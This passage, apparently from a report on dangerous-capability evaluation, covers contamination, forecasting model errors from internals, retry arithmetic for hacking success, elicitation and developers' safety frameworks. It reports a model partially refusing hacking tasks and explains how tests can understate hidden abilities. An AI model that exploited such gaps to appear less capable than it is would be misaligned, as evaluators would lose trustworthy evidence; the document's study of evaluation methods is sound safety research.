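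The criticism doesn't weaken Anthropic's argument about memorization, since the small models could not have memorized unreported flaws either. It is more relevant to how Mythos Preview found the flaws. If a small model can spot a flaw when shown the right lines, the flaw probably belongs to a familiar type, and any large model's training data describes many flaws of each familiar type. Mythos Preview may therefore have found new instances of known kinds of mistakes. That is hardly reassuring for people who defend computer systems, because a flaw doesn't have to be of a new type for an attacker to exploit it.

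### The failures behind the successes

A success on a new problem shows that the model could solve that problem. To estimate its chances on the next one, an evaluator also needs to know how often it failed, and most published accounts leave that out. The 88 AI results in djbinder's top 300 came from at most 300 problems, but nobody has published how many attempts they took or how many of the remaining problems the same models tried and failed to solve. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, a company that makes 500 attempts on a problem will almost certainly solve it, but a user who tries once has only that 1% chance.

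Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. It turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic acknowledged that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

OpenAI reported that for its October release it had posed about 4,000 open problems to the model and published results on 372, or 9%. By OpenAI's account, 63% of those results were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. The two figures could both be right, since a success rate depends on who chose the problems and how much computation each one received, but a prediction of the later rate based on the earlier one would have been badly wrong. OpenAI published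 its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so outsiders have little evidence of what separates the solved problems from the others.

Success on hard problems also does not guarantee success on easier ones. Models from 2025 that could solve olympiad problems still made mistakes when they added long numbers without tools.

A better estimate comes from a list of problems fixed in advance, with every failure counted. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research-level mathematics, uses such lists. On its second set of ten problems, in June 2026, the best model got six or seven right (Howlett 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). Ten problems are too few for a precise forecast, because a model that can solve only 40% of such problems would still get six or more right about one time in six.

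## Forecasting errors from a model's internals

A success rate predicts results only on problems like those already tried, but knowing the mechanism can help predict results on other problems too. Someone who knows that the no-carry machine never carries doesn't need to run it to list the sums it will get wrong. The circuits for addition supported a few forecasts of this kind, such as errors in close carries, but did not indicate other errors. Several groups have asked whether internal evidence can forecast errors more generally, and whether it is better than simpler signs such as the model's confidence.

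### Checking one answer at a time

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They took mechanisms that earlier researchers had proposed and checked, and used questions Llama answered correctly to locate them inside the model. They then changed the questions in ways that should not matter and tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

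In one task, the model reads "Ana and Ben were working at the store. Ben decided to give a book to" and has to output Ana, the name that appears only once. According to the accepted account, the model works out whether that name came first or second and then outputs the name in that position. The researchers used activation patching to search for the part of the internal values that carries the position, adjusting which part they patched until the output changed as the account predicts.

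*Counterfactual simulation* tests whether this position signal works on a new question. Suppose the model answers "Ana", the first name. The researchers copy the position signal from that question into one the model is known to answer correctly. In this second question, Carl and Dora are at school and Carl gives away a pen, so the right answer is Dora, the second name. If the copied signal clearly means "first", the model now answers "Carl". The researchers repeat this with other verified questions, and the score is the share of runs that give the expected name. A weak signal works in some questions and not in others, so a low score is a warning that "Ana" may be wrong.

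The method can miss an error if the signal is clear but wrong. If the signal clearly indicates "second" and the model answers "Ben", the copied signal will produce the second name every time, and the wrong answer will get a high score. In the paper's method, researchers can also take the expected position from the question itself. That avoids the problem, but they must already know the right answer, so there is little left to forecast.

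In *value probing*, which involves no copying, the researchers train a simple classifier on the verified questions to read "first" or "second" from the signal, and use the classifier's certainty on a new question as the forecast. The model's answer is probably right if the classifier gives 98% to "first", and an error is more likely if it gives only 55%. This can work before the model has answered, whereas counterfactual simulation needs the answer.

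Huang and colleagues compared both methods with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output tokens, and with an ordinary probe. The probe learns from examples of right and wrong answers to predict correctness from the model's internal values at the end of the question. They scored every method by *AUC-ROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

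The table shows each method's score on the original questions and on altered ones. For confidence, it gives the best score from four versions on each set.

| Task | Change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name that appears once | Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Whether a price is in a range | another currency sign | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
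| Country of a city | another language | 0.836 → 0.908 | 0.895 → 0.808 | 0.603 → 0.691 | 0.924 → 0.939 |
| MMLU exam questions | a misleading fifth option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Hiding knowledge of Harry Potter | reworded request | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.774 → 0.649 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

The ordinary probe did well on the original questions, but its performance fell the most on altered ones, probably because it had learned signs of correctness that held only for the originals. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes in the study.

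Counterfactual simulation helps more when researchers understand the task better. On altered questions, it beats confidence by about 0.23 in the first two tasks, whose mechanisms are well known, but by only 0.03 to 0.04 in the other three. For MMLU, the known mechanism covers how the model picks one of the options, but not how it handles the law or algebra in the question. The comparison favors confidence, because an evaluator could not know in advance which version of it would work best. The advantage of counterfactual simulation also grows when a change disrupts the model more. In the city task, the question follows two worked examples. When the example cities were from Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate and both methods scored 0.93. When they were from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and confidence scored 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

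These scores come from test sets in which half the answers are wrong. Errors are rarer in practice, so a larger share of the warnings are mistaken. For example, the model still got 91% of the price questions right with the new currency sign. A detector with an AUC-ROC of about 0.88 might catch 80% of wrong answers while flagging 20% of right ones. Out of 1,000 such answers, it would flag 72 of the 90 wrong ones and 182 of the 910 right ones, so more than two thirds of its warnings would be mistaken.

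A model can also get an early internal step right and a later one wrong. Huang and colleagues found that some signals in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right.

### Bracket models with the same score and different rules

A more ambitious forecast would predict how a model will treat a whole class of untested inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested, like `(())`, or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like `))`. A model could therefore get every training answer right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The string `)(` separates these rules because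 it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but its first bracket closes something that was never opened.

All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kinds. On badly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, 66 models accepted every string, as expected if they count brackets, and 28 rejected at least 90%, as expected if they check the nesting. Another 18 accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shallow heuristic for familiar strings, because it gets half of the familiar bad strings wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic is left over from early training and that the models suppress it only on familiar inputs.

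The researchers then looked for signs of the nesting rule using familiar strings only. In some models, an attention head distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point in the string. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the badly nested strings. However, only 68% of the models that rejected most of these strings had such a head.

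To test real forecasts, the researchers tried to identify which held-out models follow the nesting rule. They compared AUC-ROC scores for predictions based on the attention head, on a set of general attention statistics, and on the training settings alone (number of layers, heads per layer and amount of weight decay).

| Evidence | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
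|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who has already trained many similar models would therefore forecast errors better from the settings than from the model's internals. Internal evidence becomes useful when the settings are new, but it is also less accurate then.

A second experiment used 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows sentence structure moves "does" to the front, while one that moves the first auxiliary verb begins with "Doesn't". The presence of an attention head that focuses on the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which models would follow the structural rule, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76.

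### A pattern that worked against the rule it predicted

Li and colleagues used ablation to test whether the attention heads in the bracket models carry out the nesting rule, making every head spread its attention evenly. Models with *violation-detecting* heads, which attend to the offending positions, became worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected. Other models had *sign-matching* heads, which attend to the offending positions only if the whole string ends with too many closing brackets, and to the remaining positions otherwise. These models became better at rejecting badly nested strings, so their attention pattern had interfered with the nesting rule even though it accompanied it.

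A forecast can therefore be right even if the causal explanation behind it is wrong. Li and colleagues compare this with genetics, where researchers can link red hair to tolerance of painkillers without assuming that one causes the other.

Li and colleagues call the reversal a proof that such cases exist, not a general result. It shows up when they classify heads by their behavior on the badly nested strings. The forecasts used behavior on familiar strings, and ablating heads classified that way tended to make both kinds of model worse. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to the offending positions on badly nested ones. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

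Forecasting without a causal account also requires data to establish a correlation. Li and colleagues could check theirs against the observed behavior of hundreds of models on unfamiliar strings, but an evaluator with one new frontier model has no such population. Huang and colleagues needed only one model, and there the signals that the model used to produce its answers were more reliable than those it did not use. The two studies are compatible because Huang and colleagues forecast individual answers, while Li and colleagues forecast which rule a model has learned.

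The ablations also show why researchers should not test circuits only on benchmark questions. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it substantially changed behavior on badly nested strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

### A contest to forecast fragile answers

A July 2026 contest, described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), took up the same problem for olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes. They may use the model's weights, internal values and token probabilities. The organizers find the true outcomes by running the models on altered versions of the problems.

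Mathematicians produced these versions by turning problems into templates. One template leaves the side lengths of a triangle blank, and a short program calculates the answer for any permitted lengths. Other changes include rewording, typing errors, irrelevant facts and expert edits that leave the problem with no solution. In examples the organizers selected, rewording one problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typing errors in another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%.

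The organizers planned to use 150 problems for development and 30 unpublished ones for the final test, or about 240 test cases across eight models. They tried two simple methods on one small model. A probe of its internal values was right up to 58.4% of the time, and a classifier based on how uncertain the model seemed while reasoning was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither method uses an explanation of how the model solves the problem.

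The contest's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, lists an October 25 deadline for entries and a December 11 workshop. The organizers planned to publish the final ranking on December 1, but no official ranking seems to have been public by early December.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) gives an early indication. Whenever two of the small models had a label for the same problem, the labels agreed, so fragility seemed to depend more on the problem than on the model. The team trained probes to estimate how long a reference model would reason about a problem, using a model's internal values after it had processed that problem. They then predicted that answers to problems needing less reasoning would survive changes.

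| Method | Hidden cases, small models (14) | Hidden cases, main track (21) | Published cases (34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time for each model | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Length of the problem text | – | 12 | 24 |
| Probe for difficulty | 10 | 14 | 28 |

Guessing by coin toss would match or beat the probe's score on the hidden cases about 9% of the time in either track. Results on the published cases look better, but Ishraq and colleagues had used those cases to decide that easier problems should count as robust. A model given only which words each problem contained ranked the published cases almost as well as the probe, with an AUC-ROC of 0.87 against 0.88, so much of the useful information may be available from the problem itself. On the older MATH problems, answers to easier problems were instead more fragile.

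The team also pushed one model's internal values along the direction the probe used to estimate difficulty. The probe's later readings changed, but the model reasoned for as long as before. Like the sign-matching heads, the direction predicted something it did not appear to control, although the team tested only one layer and one strength of push.

It is also unclear how much the contest's labels reveal about a model's method. Ishraq and colleagues found that a contradictory premise was the change most likely to decide whether an answer counted as fragile, though this estimate is based on only seven problems. In a separate test, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B detected the contradiction in none of 274 attempts and gave the original problem's answer in 44% of them. A model could have a sound method for solving the original problem and still fail to check whether an altered version makes sense.

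With a small dataset, it is easy to find a forecasting method that works well on that data but worse on new cases. Ishraq and colleagues report that the organizers' score of 58.4% came from choosing the best of many layers. The average layer scored 50.1%, and choosing the layer on separate data gave 55.2%. The team made a similar mistake when it picked the best of twelve measures on the published cases. That measure had an AUC-ROC of 0.867 on those cases but got only 4 of the 14 hidden cases right.

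### Why frontier models are harder

Counterfactual simulation starts from a mechanism that researchers already understand, but nobody yet understands the mechanisms a model uses to plan an intrusion or troubleshoot a laboratory procedure. Huang and colleagues suggest that partial knowledge is enough, but their results show much smaller gains in some cases where knowledge was partial. The method also finds its signals using questions that the model answers correctly. Researchers can therefore use it to predict that a demonstrated ability will fail on a new input, but not to show that a model has an ability it has never displayed. Evaluators worried about false reassurance need to detect those undisplayed abilities.

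The tasks in these studies are also short. Most end in a name, a yes or no, or a number, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions and react to what it finds after each. Tracing new mechanisms is not yet reliable enough to cover these longer tasks, since Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic got useful insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they traced. An evaluator who forecasts failures only from that quarter may be relying on unusually simple prompts.

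Large models are harder to examine in practice. Counterfactual simulation has to run the model again for every verified question it uses, and Huang and colleagues did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required. The contest organizers state in their instructions that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fits in memory. Ishraq and colleagues found that it needed 217.6 gigabytes in the contest's published software setup, where 95 were available. They made a fixed guess for each of the model's 11 cases without looking inside it.

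Outside evaluators often have no access to a closed model's weights, so only the developer can do this work or allow others to do it. There seems to be no public example from 2026 of anyone using circuit evidence before a release to judge whether a model had a dangerous capability. The biological and hacking assessments described earlier relied on test scores, trials, transcripts and expert judgment.

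Internal evidence can already help in a more modest way, by suggesting which inputs to try. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Gurnee and colleagues inspected a model's attention patterns in a counting task, proposed a specific way it might fail, and built a kind of visual illusion to test the idea. Outsiders can then try such an input on the model without access to its weights and without having to trust the account of the mechanism that led to it.

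## What each kind of evidence predicts about dangerous capabilities

Lookup, shallow heuristics and general procedures fail in different places, and a standard test can misjudge each of them.

| Method | Where to expect failure | Evidence that can reveal it | How a standard test misjudges the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Questions with no stored answer | New or reworded questions; searches of training data; traces in which an agent recites the answer | Overstates it for new tasks; understates it if the model has stored dangerous facts that the test leaves out |
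| Shallow heuristic | Inputs on which the regularity breaks down | Questions designed to break the suspected rule; tests with the question hidden; a traced circuit | Overstates it if the regularity holds throughout the test; understates it if the test consists mostly of exceptions |
| General procedure | Long tasks, where slips add up | Success on many kinds of new question; repeated attempts; credit for single steps | Usually understates it if the model gets one attempt, no tools or no partial credit |

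The evidence in the third column varies in strength. A collapse on reworded questions, like the one Schaeffer and colleagues saw, is convincing, but a small drop in a capable model's score is weak evidence of what the model has stored. It can remain unclear whether a model relied on memory even when there are near-copies in its training data, like those Spiesberger and colleagues found, or traces like those Milner and colleagues examined.

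### Does it matter how the model knows?

One argument is that contaminated scores exaggerate risk and evaluators should discount them. A test's questions are a small sample of what a criminal might ask, and if a model has memorized them, its score is no longer good evidence of how it would answer the rest. False alarms can also keep a useful model from researchers and defenders and take up experts' time. OpenAI warned in its audit of SWE-bench Pro that flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

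The opposing argument is that the mechanism matters little, because working instructions do the same harm whether the model recalled them or derived them. People who misuse a model can also look things up themselves, and they can give the model a search engine, so even a model that relies on stored answers is not limited to those in its weights.

However, misusers' ability to look things up is also a reason to discount some scores, because a model adds little danger if they could easily find the same instructions without it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a type of capability only if it could lead to severe harm that people could not already cause, at the same scale or cost, with tools like those of 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts the harm a model adds to a baseline without generative AI. Under both policies, a fact matters less if it is easy to find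 elsewhere, whether or not the model memorized it. A memorized detail could still add real danger if it came from an obscure paper that a novice would never find.

Which argument is right therefore depends mostly on how well documented the harmful task is. The biological thresholds described earlier separate known weapons from new ones, and OpenAI makes a similar distinction in cybersecurity. A model can reach OpenAI's High level by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, and published techniques may be enough for that. To reach the Critical level, a model must find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Reproducing memorized exploits is poor evidence that a model can do either.

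A model can be dangerous even when evaluators are right to discount its benchmark score. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra scored far lower on a hacking benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities than on the original. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classifies Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. An attacker may need far less capability than the original score suggested.

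Many harmful projects would probably mix published and unpublished steps. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and a model gets 99% of the published steps right but only half of the unpublished ones, which it has to work out itself. If all 20 steps are published, it completes the project 82% of the time (0.99<sup>20</sup>). If five are unpublished, it completes the project less than 3% of the time (0.99<sup>15</sup> × 0.5<sup>5</sup>). A test made up of published steps would give the same high score in both cases.

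### Retries and long chains

The danger of an unreliable method depends on what happens after a mistake. If an attacker can check each output and try again, a low success rate is enough. A model that succeeds on 5% of tries has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 tries, because its chance of failing all 60 is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5%.

| Tries | At least one success, at 5% per try | At least one success, at 1% per try |
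|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% |
| 300 | practically 100% | 95% |

Hackers often get this kind of feedback, because a crash or a successful login shows at once that an attempt worked. Meta counts a hacking challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, since real attackers also get several chances. But a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would still fail such a challenge 60% of the time, while an attacker who used it to try 60 times would nearly always succeed.

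But if 20 steps must all succeed and nobody can correct a mistake, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the chain with a probability of 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, by the same formula as for close carries in long sums. If someone can check each step and repeat it once if it fails, the success rate per step rises to 99.75% and the chance of completing the chain to 95%. A model that gets 99% of steps right without any checking would complete it only 82% of the time, so noticing mistakes can matter more than making fewer of them. A laboratory procedure may be closer to the case without retries, because a mistake may not show until much later and the result may not reveal which step went wrong.

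Meta found a similar gap between completing single steps and completing whole chains when it tested four models on ten practice systems from the training site Hack The Box. On average, the models completed 41% to 54% of the intermediate steps, but they did not fully break into any system. Whenever a model failed a step, the testers gave it the result and let it continue. Evaluators can use this design to learn which steps a model could do for a person who can manage the others.

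The calculations above assume that tries are independent, which is often untrue of shallow heuristics. The no-carry machine answers 52 to 27 + 35 every time. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of breaking into each of 100 systems on every try, while another always breaks into the same five and never into the rest. Both have an average success rate of 5%. After 60 tries at each system, the first model will have broken into about 95 of them, and the second into the same five.

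An attacker targeting a particular victim would prefer the first model, but one willing to attack anyone could use either. The 5% average is not reassuring in either case. Evaluators can tell the two models apart by repeating every task and reporting each task's results separately.

### Why failing a test is weak evidence of inability

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task at least sometimes, but a failure shows only that the model did not do it with the instructions, tools and number of attempts it was given. *Elicitation* means finding the conditions under which a model performs best.

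In cases described earlier, GPT-J performed better after a one-line instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed better after it was given access to code. The models whose biology knowledge O'Brien and colleagues had tried to suppress performed better after further training.

A model may also fail because its safety training makes it partly refuse a task. Meta found that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice about a hacking challenge without carrying out any of the steps. The model solved the most Cybench challenges overall but none of the hard ones, while the other three models each solved 12.5% of the hard ones. Meta suggests that partial refusals may have contributed to gpt-oss-120b's failure on the hard challenges.

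Meta tried a range of instructions for each type of test and reported the best result. On written chemistry and biology questions, its own coding model appeared to do best with no general instructions. But Meta gave the agents only basic tools, and acknowledges that this may have hidden some of their abilities. It also did not fine-tune the model to bring out harmful skills, because it assumed that someone misusing the model would not be an expert in developing language models. This is a serious gap for a model with published weights, since anyone with the necessary skill can fine-tune it. OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of what evaluators should do when a company plans to release the weights. Meta says it intends to explore fine-tuning in future evaluations.

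Even with the best instructions and tools, it takes many failures to rule out a low success rate. A model that succeeds on 26% of tries will fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures rule out only rates above about 26% with 95% confidence. Sixty failures rule out rates above about 5%. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 60 tries has less than a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, an evaluator would need about 1,700 failures in a row.

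A model's failure is better evidence that it lacks an ability when determined efforts to bring out that ability also fail. In the same study, long retraining on the missing subject did not give the filtered models the ability, which is much stronger evidence of ignorance than a low score on the original test.

### What the safety frameworks require

The three largest US developers all have policies that address elicitation, in varying detail. OpenAI commits to testing versions of its models that hardly ever refuse for safety reasons, at their highest settings and with the best available *scaffolds* (software that gives a model tools and instructions). It regards any single round's result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling, on capabilities". OpenAI first runs automated tests with preset warning levels on every covered model. Its safety advisory group can then ask for deeper investigation,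 such as expert testing or laboratory studies.

These rules come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No replacement seems to be public, and OpenAI still used the framework's thresholds when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

In April 2026, Google published version 3.1 of its framework, which also covers Google DeepMind's models. Google aims to test models with "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with them. The framework also sets alert thresholds meant to warn Google before a model reaches a critical level. Google says evaluators need to be conservative because other people may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities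 than we put into assessing risk". It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google does.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) is less specific. Anthropic promises to work seriously on finding out whether its models pose a risk, for instance by testing what they can do, and must publish the evidence in risk reports every three to six months. The policy doesn't list required tests, because Anthropic cannot yet say in detail which ones will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It mentions matching the effort of likely adversaries only in its history of changes, under a 2024 revision.

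None of the three companies explicitly asks for a contamination check, or for evidence of how a model gets its answers, in its rules for assessing capabilities. OpenAI comes closest, because it can consider the "methodological robustness of evaluation results" in its decisions, which could include contamination. Google mentions reviewing training data, but only as a possible security measure against tampering. Anthropic plans to use mechanistic interpretability to help assess how its models tend to behave, but not what they can do. It also wants outside reviewers who know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead.

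Developers do run such checks on other tests. The Mythos Preview system card includes Anthropic's contamination analysis in its chapter on general capabilities, rather than in the chapters on weapons and hacking. Anthropic's studies of the model's internals are in the chapter on alignment, which covers whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

The lack of a contamination requirement is easier to defend for thresholds about known weapons and published attack methods than for thresholds about new weapons or unknown flaws. Companies can't yet supply evidence about the mechanisms a model uses for most dangerous tasks, but they could report whether their dangerous-capability tests were public before training and how the model did on new versions of them.

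### Predicting success question by question

An average score does not show which tasks a model will fail. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to predict success on individual questions. They had a language model follow written guidelines to rate each question on 18 scales, which measure demands such as logical reasoning and specialized knowledge. One scale measures *atypicality*, or how unusual the question is.

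The researchers then used each model's past results to estimate how demanding a question it can handle on each scale. A model that can handle reasoning up to level 4 but specialized knowledge only up to level 2 will probably fail a question that needs level 4 knowledge, even if its benchmark average is high. A statistical predictor combines the ratings into a probability of success.

Microsoft Research, which took part in the study, reported that the predictor was about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Its advantage over predictors based on the question text was largest on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data. The 88% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models succeed, because always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that gets 80% of questions right.

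Later attempts to predict a model's individual answers from its internals, such as those by Huang and colleagues and by Ishraq and colleagues, have had mixed results.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could use the atypicality scale to look for memorization. If a model's success falls sharply on more unusual questions while the other demands stay the same, it may be relying on familiar material. But Zhou and colleagues developed their predictor on ordinary benchmark questions, not on long attacks or laboratory work. An evaluator could rate each step of a harmful task and multiply the predicted success rates, but small errors would compound. If the predicted rate is 95% for each of 20 steps and the true rate is 90%, the evaluator would expect the whole task to succeed 36% of the time, when it would actually succeed 12% of the time.

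### An order of work with limited access

Outside evaluators can usually send requests to a model and record its actions, but they can't inspect its weights or training data. They should generally start with checks that take few resources or that show whether later checks are necessary. The resource estimates below are based on the designs of published studies or are rough judgments.

| Step | What it helps to establish | Main cost |
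|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the harmful task and find out what a search engine already provides | Whether recalled answers add danger | A small amount of expert time |
| 2. Check the test and read the traces of successful attempts | Whether tasks are faulty or answers copied | Reviewers' time; OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro needed 1,430 human reviews (five for each of 286 tasks) |
| 3. Repeat the tasks with better instructions and tools | Whether failures come from slips or poor elicitation | Computation; up to 100 hours of running time for 40 challenges with ten 15-minute attempts each |
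| 4. Reword questions, change details or hide the question | Whether the model relies on stored answers or heuristics | Little computation, but expert time to keep the difficulty equal |
| 5. Test on new, unpublished tasks | Whether the ability extends beyond known material | Expert writing and checking, repeated as new models come out |
| 6. Compare people who have the model with people who don't | How much help the model adds | Participants' and graders' time; 288 working hours for 18 biologists with 16 hours each |
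| 7. Examine the training data and the model's internals | Whether the test leaked, and sometimes how the model gets its answers | The developer's cooperation and specialists' time |

AI reviewers can reduce the human work needed for the second step. In OpenAI's audit, human reviewers agreed with the AI agents' categories in 74% of cases but also found problems that the agents had missed. An evaluator could have agents examine every task and have human reviewers check only the successes that matter most to the decision.

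Not every evaluation needs all seven steps. If a model reliably completes a well-documented harmful task in the third step and adds to what a search engine provides, the evaluator already has good reason to recommend safeguards, whether or not the model memorized the method. For a threshold that concerns new weapons or unknown flaws, the evaluator should go on to the fifth step even if the model scores perfectly on published tasks. If a model fails, more attempts and better tools are usually a better use of money than further tests for memorization, because there is no high score for memorization to explain.

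Evaluators should ask early for a version of the model without safety refusals, because otherwise the third step may measure only how often the model refuses. They can also ask the developer to search the training data for the test questions, which costs far less than tracing a circuit and doesn't require the developer to share the data. With token probabilities, they could run contamination detectors such as CoDeC. With full access to the weights, they could train the model further or study its internals. Further training is usually the better one to fund first, because it can reveal an ability the model has never displayed.
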